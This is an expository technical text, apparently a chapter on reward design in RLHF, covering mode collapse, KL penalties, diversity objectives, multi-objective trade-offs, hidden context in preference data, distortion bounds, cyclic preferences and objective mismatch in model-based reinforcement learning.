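The condition about time hardly matters when training treats the whole response as one action. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assigns a utility to every complete sequence of events without assuming anything about how the steps relate. Extra conditions are needed only to split that utility into a reward for each step.

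A single number can represent any complete and transitive ranking of a finite set of responses, because the designer can score each response by how many others it beats. A length limit makes the set of possible responses finite, though enormous. Even a ranking that puts safety first and quality second fits on one scale, because every safe response can score above every unsafe one.

A ranking does not determine how far apart the scores should be. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 put three poems in the same order as scores of 0, 1 and 100. Suppose one model always writes the middle poem and another writes the best and the worst equally often. Both average 1 under the first set of scores, but under the second set the model that varies averages 50 while the other still averages 1. Comparing models therefore requires preferences about risk, which are the 

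preferences that independence and continuity constrain. Even these preferences fix the scores only up to a choice of zero and unit. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to expressions in a language because a reward of 7 has no meaning until somebody connects it to preferences.

An objective is expressible if a suitable reward exists, but someone still has to specify that reward by writing it down. Abel and colleagues' algorithm needs a list of acceptable policies, and nobody has such a list for goldfish poems. Comparing every pair among ten poems takes 45 comparisons, so labellers can cover only a tiny sample of the possible poems, and the reward model has to estimate scores for the rest. Even an objective that is easy to express can be misspecified, as in the boat race, where OpenAI could have rewarded finishing quickly but trained on a different reward.

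For single responses, the theorems leave three difficulties: the designer may not know the ranking, the preferences may form cycles (the next section covers how reward models handle these), and some answers may be incomparable. The first is by far the most common, but the theorems assume the ranking is known.

### Why an average reward ignores variety

One limit remains even when the ranking is known and every score is right. The standard objective is the average reward:

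J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y)

A policy's expected reward is the average of its responses' scores, weighted by their probabilities. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so no mixture of responses can beat always giving a single best one. Suppose poems A and B both deserve a score of 1, and the policy writes A with probability q and B otherwise. The expected reward is q + (1 − q) = 1 for every q, so a model that always writes A scores the same as one that alternates. If A deserves 1.01, always writing A becomes the only optimum.

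Maximizing even a score that captured human preferences perfectly would put all of a language model's probability on the best text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) stress in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this is not a fault in the reward, and they argue that nobody would want a model that generates only that text.

The limit follows from independence. A designer who finds A and B equally good but prefers a model that alternates between them violates this condition, because replacing half of the A's with B's should make no difference. The argument for independence assumes that only one outcome ever happens. That assumption is reasonable for a user who asks for one poem, but a teacher who wants a different poem for each of thirty pupils receives thirty outcomes from the same model and cares about how they differ. (If the teacher asks for all thirty in one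 response, the reward model can score their variety directly.) Korbak and colleagues concede that for a translation or a summary, one may want only the best output.

Indifference between A and B does not by itself push a model towards either. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training does. In their idealised model of training, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities changes at the rate

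p(A) · a(A) − p(B) · a(B)

where p is a response's current probability and a is its advantage. Say that A has probability 0.3, B has 0.2, and bad poems worth 0 share the other 0.5. The average reward is 0.5, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.5. A's term is 0.15 and B's is 0.10, so A pulls ahead although it is no better.

Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, even for equal rewards, but their formula supports a weaker claim. If A and B were the only poems, both advantages would be zero and their probabilities would not change, so the drift depends on there being worse poems and fades as those lose probability. Random sampling also pushes toward collapse. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that in a simplified setting with several good responses, training without a KL penalty eventually puts all the probability on one response.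 The theorem assumes that training never stops, so it does not show how far the collapse would go in a run of ordinary length.

### Objectives that do reward variety

Most RLHF objectives contain more than the average reward. The table uses four objectives to compare a model that always writes poem A with one that alternates between A and a second poem. Both poems score 1, and the reference model writes each half the time. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The last objective scores two samples together.

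| Objective | Always A | Half A, half B |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average reward minus KL penalty (β = 0.1) | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Average reward plus entropy bonus (weight 0.1) | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Average reward of two samples × 1 if they differ, 0 if not | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The KL penalty makes variety strictly better here because always writing A means moving away from the reference model. Korbak and colleagues think this penalty, more than reward maximisation, accounts for the success of RLHF. They view training with it as Bayesian inference, in which the reference model is the prior belief about what to write and the reward is evidence that updates it.

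The protection is only as good as the reference model and the size of β. From the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the ratio between two responses is

π*(A) / π*(B) = (π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) draw two unwelcome conclusions about the optimal policy under a KL penalty with weight β. If outputs A and B have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever β is. If the reference model writes A nine times as often as B, so does the optimal policy. If the rewards differ and β is small, even a small gap changes the ratio greatly. With the same reference model and β = 0.01, a reward 0.1 higher for B multiplies its probability relative to A by about 22,000, which makes B roughly 2,400 times as likely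 as A.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the KL penalty as a guarantee against collapse, on the grounds that every response the reference model could write keeps some probability. This is true, but the guarantee is weak because that probability could be one in a billion. The guarantee also doesn't apply when developers turn the penalty off.

As a remedy, GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good responses that the reference model seldom writes. In the nine-to-one example with β = 0.1, adding 0.22 to B's score would make the two poems equally likely. The researchers report that their method increased variety with no loss of quality, both for language models and for a model that designs molecules.

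Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by how often its outcome appears in the sampled group. On a small grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region despite an entropy bonus, while their version covered all four. Their method is harder to apply to poems because two samples are almost never identical word for word, so somebody first has to decide which poems count as the same outcome.

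*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reward unchanged but changes how training pairs are chosen. For each prompt, the method takes a pool of responses and uses the most unusual of the high-scoring ones as the preferred example and the most typical of the low-scoring ones as the rejected example. When a model was asked to invent people, this method produced up to 45.6% more variety in names, cities and jobs than ordinary DPO.

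A more direct approach is to score several responses together, which *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does by combining the success of a set of attempts with their diversity. In *Poly-EPO* (2026), the set consists of several responses to the same prompt, all of which share one reward. *SPIRAL* (2026) writes the polychromic version as

f = (average reward of the set) × (diversity of the set)

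Suppose we draw two samples and set their diversity to 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The average of f for the two good poems is then 2q(1 − q), which is 0 when the model always writes the same poem and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when q is one half. The reward is still a single number, so the limit comes from scoring responses separately. A designer who wants variety can reward it by scoring responses together.

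The designer then has to define diversity. A measure based on shared words may give a high diversity score to two poems that tell the same joke in different words, and training would favor such pairs. Multiplying quality by diversity also fixes the trade-off between them, so a set with half the quality and twice the diversity earns the same reward. The diversity measure and the trade-off are both choices about what makes a good collection of poems, and a designer can get them wrong, like any other part of the reward.

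### Answers that cannot be compared

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list the reward hypothesis as the third of three assumptions they want the field to reconsider. The others are its focus on environments over agents and its treatment of learning as a search for a final solution. They object to completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. Happiness and justice may have no common measure, and neither may a walk on the beach and a breakfast, but anyone who writes down a reward has to compare them. They still say the hypothesis hardly deserves to be called a dogma, and they ask designers to know what they give up and to stay open to other ways of describing goals. Abel and Ho's later list of alternatives includes dictionary-style rankings, constraints, logical formulas and goals that are met once a result is good enough.

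The usual defence of a single number is that the agent must choose anyway, since even sending the novelist no reply is a choice. A forum post, *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, adds that particular choices can be easy to compare even when the values involved lack a common unit. In an example it borrows from the philosopher Ruth Chang, a state policy of proportionate punishment does more for a government's legitimacy than a traffic warden's mercy over one parking ticket, even if nobody can measure justice and mercy on one scale. Chat models face many easy cases like this. For example, a useful answer to a harmless question is better than a refusal that avoids a negligible risk, and we can see this without putting helpfulness and safety on a common scale.

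The defence works for those cases, and often a third reply is better than both candidates, such as one that tells the novelist what works before saying what does not. But having to choose does not create a ranking. If labellers who find the candid and comforting replies incomparable have to pick one, they may split evenly, and the reward model will learn equal scores, as if the labellers had judged the replies equally good. If the candid reply then scores 0.1 more because it is slightly better punctuated, the best policy, with β = 0.01 and a reference model that favours neither reply, is candid about 22,000 times as often as it is comforting.

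## Rewards learned from preferences: many qualities, many people

When a labeller prefers the candid reply to the novelist over the comforting one, the dataset records which reply the labeller chose for that prompt but not the reason. The labeller may have valued honesty, disliked a cliché in the comforting reply, or followed an instruction to favour frankness. A reward model is trained on thousands of these comparisons to give each response a single score, so it has to combine different qualities and the tastes of different people. Nobody specifies how to combine them, and the formula that training produces can be surprising.

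### What a comparison leaves out

Labellers often supply more detail than the reward model receives. For early versions of Claude, they rated each pair of responses on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other, with no option for a tie. Developers then reduced each rating to a winner and a loser, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*. The winner only has to be better than the other response, so if two replies to a medical question both give a dangerous dose, one still enters the dataset as the chosen response.

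Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, note that labellers usually receive detailed instructions on which styles and values to favour, and ask whether paid workers apply those instructions or their own values. The resulting dataset does not record which they applied, so a reward model may partly predict how well a response fits a company's guidelines, even though people describe its score as a measure of human preference.

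How the options are presented also affects which one people choose. Lambert lists prefix bias, in which the opening of a response influences the verdict too much, and observes that users may think a reasoning model less intelligent if it answers too fast. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds fatigue, culture and expertise as influences on the choice. Preferences also change as people work. A labeller who has just read forty goldfish poems may be tired of rhyming couplets, but standard training treats the next judgement as independent of the earlier ones.

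Lambert and colleagues trace these problems to three ideas that RLHF treats as interchangeable: the measurable costs of control engineering, the rewards of reinforcement learning, and people's changeable preferences. The idea of reward comes from the study of animal behaviour. The same action in the same situation should always earn the same reward, but people's preferences are less consistent. People also have preferences about their preferences. For example, a novelist may enjoy flattery but wish they didn't. Researchers designed the optimisation methods in RLHF for costs and rewards, so applying them to preferences assumes that a preference has a stable numerical value, which labellers do not supply.

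Lambert and colleagues report that reward models agree with human labels about 60 to 75% of the time. Some of the disagreement is error, but some reflects real differences between users. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too verbose.

### Adding up several qualities

In their 2021 paper on reward and intelligence, Silver and colleagues argued that one reward can cover several qualities because "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives". For example, a designer who cares about helpfulness and harmlessness can multiply each by its importance and add the results. They also argued that a method for maximising one reward is general, so it covers the special cases that methods for several objectives solve.

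Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that lists of rewards are more general than single rewards, since a single reward is a list with one entry. They also point out that weighted sums cannot select some trade-offs a designer might want.

Suppose a user asks how to open a locked car without the key, and someone scores three answers from 0 to 10 for helpfulness and harmlessness. Full instructions for defeating the lock get (10, 0), and a refusal gets (0, 10). An answer that explains in general terms how locksmiths open cars, and how to find a locksmith, gets (4, 4). Let w be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on harmlessness.

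| Answer | Weighted sum | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions (10, 0) | 10w | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Refusal (0, 10) | 10(1 − w) | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Balanced answer (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

No weighting selects the balanced answer. It scores 4 for every w, while one of the extreme answers always scores at least 5 because either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5. A balanced answer worth (6, 6) would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. The (4, 4) answer loses because it lies below the straight line joining the two extremes. Vamplew and colleagues describe such options as lying in concave regions of the Pareto front, the set of options that cannot improve on one objective without losing on another.

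Averaging scores makes the extreme answers look even better. A policy that gives full instructions half the time and refuses the other half averages (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both qualities. Yet no user receives a (5, 5) answer, because half of them learn how to break into a car and the other half get no help.

A single number can still favour the balanced answer if the designer uses a different formula, such as the lower of the two scores, which gives the answers rewards of 0, 0 and 4. The designer has to apply this formula to each answer before averaging, because the lower of the mixture's two averages is 5, which is higher than the balanced answer's 4. Vamplew and colleagues add that no scalar can represent a ranking that puts one objective strictly before another, although this does not hold for a finite set of responses.

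So Silver and colleagues are right that one number can represent a trade-off, but a weighted sum is too narrow a way to compute that number. Vamplew and colleagues give a more practical reason to keep the scores separate, which is that goals change. Once the scores are added together in training, the policy contains no information about which quality earned the reward, so a designer who later wants a different balance has to train again.

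With a learned reward model, nobody chooses w. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) tested the effect of this by training a reward model on an Anthropic dataset. Labellers had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and honesty and the other half for harmlessness, but the reward model did not receive the criterion behind each label. The researchers then gave it pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chat model into giving harmful answers.

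| Training data | Scored the harmful response higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Training on both sets of labels produced a compromise that nobody had chosen. Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained a reward model to output a range of possible scores for each response, and ranked responses by a score near the bottom of that range. A response that was good by one criterion and terrible by the other ranked low, much as it would if the reward were the lower of two scores. The best version of this method ranked the harmful response higher in only 13.4% of pairs, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. The researchers tested the reward models on fixed pairs of responses and did not train a chat model against them.

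### A majority and a minority

Suppose that 60% of users prefer a short answer to some question and 40% prefer a long one, and that each labeller always picks the length they like. The Bradley–Terry formula fits these choices with a gap of

r(short) − r(long) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

This gap fits the labels perfectly, since it gives the short answer a 60% chance of winning. Reinforcement learning then treats it as a difference in quality. If the reference model writes both lengths equally often, the optimal policy under a KL penalty writes short answers 1.5^(1/β) times as often as long ones. Short answers make up 60% of the output at β = 1 and about 98% at β = 0.1, where the model rarely writes the long answers that 40% of users prefer.

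Matching the 60:40 split would not serve users well either. The policy has no information about who is asking, so with β = 1 a user gets the length they prefer only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). With β = 0.1, the figure is 60%. Both groups can get what they want only if the prompt indicates which length the user prefers.

Now suppose the minority cares five times as much. The short answer is worth 1 unit more than the long one to each member of the majority, and the long answer is worth 5 units more to each member of the minority. Averaged over all users, the long answer is better, because the minority's preference contributes 0.4 × 5 = 2 units and the majority's contributes 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. But the labels are still 60:40, so the short answer still ranks higher.

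Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

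### Why other responses change the ranking

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a user's income or the labeller's identity, mood or reading of the instructions. They prove that when labels depend on hidden context, a reward model trained with the standard loss ranks responses by their Borda count, assuming unlimited data and equally frequent comparisons between all pairs. A response's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other responses.

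This can overturn a majority preference. For example, the two answers above could be joined by a third, a padded version of the long answer that everyone considers worse than the original. From best to worst, the majority then ranks the answers short, long, padded, while the minority ranks them long, padded, short.

| Response | Wins against short | Wins against long | Wins against padded | Average |
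|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Long | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Padded | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The long answer now has the highest average, and the fitted scores put it about 0.31 above the short one, even though users' preferences haven't changed and 60% still prefer the short answer. If the reference model writes both answers equally often, the policy with β = 0.1 would write the long one about 21 times as often as the short one. The reward for an answer therefore depends partly on which other answers the developers included.

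Borda counting also gives labellers an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the majority falsely ranks the padded answer above the long one, the long answer's average drops to 40% and the short answer comes first again. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite this as a known weakness of the voting rule.

Pooling preferences can even let people who favour neither option decide between them. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulates 60 raters in three equal groups that favour concise, detailed and technical answers respectively. Raters in the first two groups are 85% consistent. If that means they pick their favoured style 85% of the time, their votes cancel out when a concise answer is compared with a detailed one, and the technical group decides which wins.

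Hidden context does less damage when it adds the same kind of random variation to every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking then normally matches the ranking by average benefit. The two rankings can differ when some responses divide people more than others do, as the Pell Grant does. In those cases, no method that uses only the winners of comparisons can always recover the averages, however much data it has.

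### How much average benefit RLHF can lose

That result assumes that labellers always pick the response they like better. Real labellers are less consistent when their preference is weak, so their choices carry some information about how much they care. Suppose the people in the 60:40 example choose with Bradley–Terry noise. The majority, whose preference is worth 1 unit, pick the short answer 73% of the time, and the minority, whose preference is worth 5, pick the long one 99% of the time. The long answer then wins 56% of all comparisons, and the fitted ranking agrees with the average benefit.

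Noise is only a partial remedy because the curve flattens. A preference five times as strong moves the choice from 73% to 99%, only about twice as far from an even split. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average benefit this can cost. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for each response. A user whose utilities differ by d picks the better response with probability σ(k · d), where k measures how sharply people distinguish between responses. (The researchers call this number β, but it is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.)

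They define distortion as the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that users could on average have been five times better off. With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

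even with infinitely many users. This comes to about 2.5 for k = 5 and 5 for k = 10. Without a limit on how far the policy can move from the reference model, RLHF is worse than this bound but never exceeds its square, which is about 25 for k = 10.

Gölz and colleagues show that, with a limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with k. Their proof uses three responses, and an example with k = 10 illustrates it. Almost all users give response C a utility of 1, A 0.1 and B 0, but one in 2,000 gives B a utility of 1 and A and C 0. The dataset contains C about 20,000 times as often as A or B, so nearly every comparison that involves A or B is against C. Both almost always lose, but the few users who prefer B make it win slightly more often, 0.055% of the time against 0.037% for A. The reward model therefore scores B above A.

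This does harm only because the policy can't freely write C. The reference model almost never writes C, and the limit keeps the policy close to the reference model, so the real choice is between A and B. RLHF picks B, which gives users an average utility of 0.0005, about a two-hundredth of the roughly 0.1 they would get from A.

Gölz and colleagues also analyse Nash learning from human feedback, which does not use scores. It searches for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any rival within the same limit. The method's distortion exactly matches the lower bound above for any reference model and mix of comparisons. In the example, a policy that always writes B would not qualify, because a rival could write A, which nearly everyone prefers to B.

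The bad case for RLHF requires an odd dataset, and Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparisons come from the reference model. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answer that question in a 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, for RLHF with reward clipping, which caps extreme scores. They find that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the dataset and the reference model. In a representative case, distortion grows roughly in proportion to k · B, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the dataset and its frequency in the reference model's output. A response that is 1,000 times rarer in the dataset makes B about 7. With no mismatch, distortion is proportional to k, which is the best any method can guarantee, up to a constant factor.

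This makes the 2025 result much less worrying for a developer who collects comparisons on the model's own responses. Lambert reports that good practice already favours such data, and that Llama 2's developers collected theirs in 14 stages as the model changed. The warning still applies to developers who reuse public comparisons between other models' answers. Gölz and colleagues extend the warning to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fits the same formula to users' votes on pairs of chat models. The top-ranked model may not be the most useful on average, and the ranking can depend on which pairs the site shows.

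A method with low distortion can still ignore a minority. If everyone in the 60:40 example cares equally, always writing the short answer gives the highest possible average utility and so a distortion of 1, the best possible score, but 40% of users never get the answer they want. The measure also assumes that a utility of 0.5 means the same for one person as for another. Lambert and colleagues note that economists dispute such comparisons between people, and that without them Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1950 rules out any method of combining rankings that meets a few basic fairness conditions.

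### Preferences that go in circles

Majority preferences can also form a cycle that no ranking fits, even when each user's preferences are consistent. Suppose three equal groups of users read three explanations of inflation, A, B, and C. One group ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two thirds of users then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

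A standard reward model gives all three explanations the same score, because each wins half of its comparisons overall. It therefore predicts an even split for every pair, although the true split is two to one. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) confirmed that such reward models do no better than random guessing on cyclic preferences.

A single labeller who weighs several qualities can also produce a cycle, for example by choosing whichever response is better on two qualities out of three. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that language models' choices may form cycles for a related reason, because their answers may reflect several orderings that are each consistent. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) hypothesizes that qualities like safety and truthfulness mostly produce a stable ranking, while stylistic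 qualities such as brevity produce cycles. If so, cycles would matter most when a model chooses between responses that are already good.

To represent cycles, Zhang and colleagues replace the single score with one or more pairs of numbers. With one pair, response A becomes (a₁, a₂) and response B becomes (b₁, b₂), and the score of A against B is

s(A over B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

The chance that A wins is σ(s). If the second number is always 1, the formula reduces to a₁ − b₁, the ordinary Bradley–Terry gap. Otherwise it can represent cyclic preferences, where A tends to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A. For example, let A be (1, 0), B (−0.5, 0.87) and C (−0.5, −0.87), three points evenly spaced around a circle. The score is then 0.87 for A over B, for B over C and for C over A, so the first response in each of these pairs wins about 70% of the time. The network processes each response only once,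 so comparing all pairs among eight responses takes 8 readings, while a judge that reads two responses at a time would need 28.

When preferences among the three explanations form a cycle, each one loses to another, so there is no single best response for the policy to learn. Nash learning would instead give each explanation a probability of one third.

### Reinforcement learning with several scores

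Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, replace the scalar reward with this kind of preference model. Their model gives each response three pairs of numbers, which they describe as roughly separating helpfulness from verbosity, accuracy from fluency, and safety from directness. The policy writes eight responses to each prompt. For each pair of numbers, the method calculates how well a response does on average against the other seven. It then normalises each of the three results within the group, as GRPO does with a single score, so that they are on a common scale. It adds them using weights that the preference model sets for each prompt, and GRPO uses the total as the advantage.

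A monitor also tracks how much of the variation between responses comes from each pair. If one pair's share grows far beyond its starting level, the policy may be exploiting that quality. The monitor then lowers that pair's weight and strengthens the KL penalty.

Umer and colleagues started every run from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained both reward models on the same comparisons. The table shows results after three passes through the prompts, with 8-billion-parameter reward models. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are corrected for length.

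| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench (out of 10) | WildBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3 | 7.90 | 35.9 |
| GRPO with a scalar reward model | 41.9 | 7.69 | 35.4 |
| General Preference Reinforcement Learning | 56.5 | 8.33 | 38.0 |

On AlpacaEval, the new method's responses were about 15% shorter than those of GRPO with a scalar reward, and its advantage shrinks from 14.6 points to 7.8 without the length correction. Its gains on the other tests are modest. The scalar run had peaked before the third pass, so stopping it earlier would have narrowed the gap. All the AlpacaEval figures come from a GPT-4 Turbo judge.

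In experiments that removed parts of the method, using one pair of numbers instead of three lowered the AlpacaEval score from 56.5 to 44.2. Since one pair can already represent a cycle, this difference probably comes more from scoring several qualities separately than from handling cycles. Using a shared scale for all three pairs lowered the score by about 4 points and made responses longer. Switching off the monitor lowered the score by 3.7 points after three passes and 8.7 after five.

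The method still adds up qualities, so it does not fix the problem with the locked car. If training puts the helpfulness and harmlessness scores of the three answers on a common scale and adds them with equal weights, the two extreme answers get advantages of 0.16 each and the balanced answer gets −0.32. Umer and colleagues prove that a policy cannot gain by improving one quality at the expense of the others if the weighted losses exceed the weighted gain. That is true of any weighted sum. Their method adds the rescaling, which keeps one quality from dominating merely because its scores vary more.

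### Who makes the final choice

Other methods keep the qualities separate for longer. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) train one reward model per teacher, so the reward is a vector with one number per teacher. They then train a set of policies that each weight the teachers differently, and users pick the one that suits them. The method worked well on simulated robots and a lunar lander, but training a separate policy for every weighting takes a lot of compute when each policy is a large language model.

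Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, avoid this by training one language model to follow weights in its prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, their method keeps shifting the focus to the weightings on which the model currently does worst. Training took about 9 hours of GPU time, a tenth of the time needed to train separate models, and gave the best range of trade-offs on most of their tasks. But the reward for each weighting is still a weighted sum, so no such prompt would make the balanced answer about the car the optimum.

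Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, argue that adding rewards before training makes the objectives compete within each update. They train a separate policy for each reward, plus one negative policy that learns to produce responses that fail on any of them. In practice, all of these are one language model with different learned prefixes. When the model writes an answer, it combines their predictions for each token:

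π(y) ∝ π₁(y)^α₁ · π₂(y)^α₂ / π₋(y)^γ

Here π₁ and π₂ are the policies for the two rewards, π₋ is the negative policy, and α₁, α₂ and γ are weights that a user or developer can change without retraining.

Combining policies is closer to combining rewards than the title suggests. Each ideal policy is proportional to the reference model times an exponential of its reward, so multiplying policies adds their rewards in the exponent. Without the negative policy, the ideal result is exactly the policy for a weighted sum of the rewards. The negative policy can change that result because its penalty can depend on the worst score. Suppose all three weights are 1 and the penalty is 10 minus the lower of the two scores. The extreme answers about the car then total 10 − 10 = 0 and the balanced answer totals 8 − 6 = 2, so the balanced answer now wins. A single reward with the same formula would have the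 same optimum, so any further advantage of combining policies must come from easier training.

Liang and colleagues do find such an advantage, although it varies widely. On science questions with one reward for accuracy and another for format, their method beat the strongest alternative by 17.8 points with one small model and by 0.6 with another. Much of the larger gain was in format. On the harder of the two tests, 81% of their method's answers were correctly formatted, compared with 26% for the strongest alternative, while its accuracy was 33%, compared with 28%.

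All of these methods need someone, or something, to settle the trade-off:

| Method | What settles the trade-off |
|---|---|
| One scalar reward model | The labellers, their instructions and the mix of comparisons |
| General Preference Reinforcement Learning | Weights learned from comparisons, adjusted by the monitor |
| Weights in the prompt | Whoever writes the prompt |
| Combined policies | Whoever sets the weights when the model is used, and the designer of the penalty |
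| One reward model per teacher | Whoever picks a policy from the set |

Letting users choose the weights works well for matters of taste, such as the length of an answer, because the choice mainly affects the user who makes it. It works badly when the choice can harm other people. Lee and colleagues illustrate their 80:20 prompt with a question about how to make a bomb, and a user who wanted the instructions would set the weight on harmlessness to zero. A developer therefore has to decide which weights users may change and how far, and cannot settle this by collecting comparisons between responses.

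## What objective mismatch means

The term objective mismatch comes from research on agents that learn to predict their surroundings and then plan with those predictions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, define it as optimising one objective in the hope of improving a second, "often uncorrelated" one. The agents they studied have two parts. A dynamics model takes in the current state and an action and predicts the next state. A planner tries out many sequences of actions inside the dynamics model and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. The two parts have separate objectives:

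dynamics model: maximise the sum of log p(next state | state, action) over the recorded data

planner: maximise the expected total reward of the planned actions

The dynamics model's objective leaves out the reward, so it weights every prediction equally. For an agent that balances a pole, a small prediction error can ruin the episode when the pole is nearly upright, but the same error makes no difference once the pole is falling and can't be recovered.

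Lambert and colleagues trace the practice to system identification, a branch of engineering in which people collect data from the whole range of situations, fit one accurate model and use it for any task. That works if the data is plentiful and covers that whole range. But a learning agent tries to learn from little data, and most of it comes from situations on the way to its goal.

There is also a theorem that seems to justify training for accuracy. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give it in this form:

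error in the estimated total reward ≤ √2 · γ · R / (1 − γ)² · (√ε_model + 2√ε_policy)

Here R is the largest reward for one step, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts with each step of delay. The dynamics model's average prediction error is ε_model, and ε_policy measures how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data. If both are zero, the planner's estimates are exact. Otherwise, the bound can be uninformative even when the model is very accurate. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99, ε_policy is zero and ε_model is 0.0001, the bound on the error is 140, although the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100.

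### The 2020 experiments

Lambert and colleagues tested whether dynamics models that predicted better also led to better control, using 1,000 models for CartPole and 2,400 for Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They measured the likelihood each model assigned to recorded transitions and the reward a planner earned with it over 10 trials. If reward depended only on accuracy, the two measures would be perfectly correlated.

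| Data used to score the predictions | CartPole | Half Cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert runs | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| The learning agent's own runs | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Points from across the whole range of states | −0.06 | 0.19 |

These correlations are weak for measures that developers had assumed would move together. On CartPole, the correlation disappears as the test data spreads beyond expert runs. Half Cheetah doesn't follow this pattern, and Lambert and colleagues link its odd result on expert data to early trials in which something went wrong and the runner could not recover.

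They also tracked CartPole models during training on data from the whole range of states. For models that predicted a probability distribution instead of a single outcome, the planner's reward peaked and then fell, while prediction error on held-out data was still slowly falling after 500 passes. Choosing the model with the lowest prediction error would therefore have given a worse controller than choosing an earlier one.

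In one experiment, they altered a dynamics model that had earned a reward of 176 on CartPole, close to the maximum of about 180. They adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, searching for changes that lowered the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. This shows that two models can look equally good by their training objective when one is far worse for the task. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the attack was deliberate.

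As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to transitions close to the best path through the task. They multiplied each transition's loss by

ω = c · e^(−d)

where d is its distance from that path and c is a constant. A transition at distance 2 therefore counts about 0.14 times as much as one on the path. They sampled 25 million CartPole transitions to draw training sets from, and according to the project's website, *mbrl mismatch*, they evaluated 25 models for each combination of settings. Weighting helped mainly with fewer than about 1,000 data points, and made results more variable with larger sets. Data from too close to the best path also did harm, because the planner sometimes strayed from the path and the model couldn't predict what would happen there.

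The larger drawback is that this method needs the best path in advance, and finding that path is most of the task. Weighting transitions by their reward would avoid this, but Lambert and colleagues point out that it would emphasize states near the goal and neglect the steps leading there.

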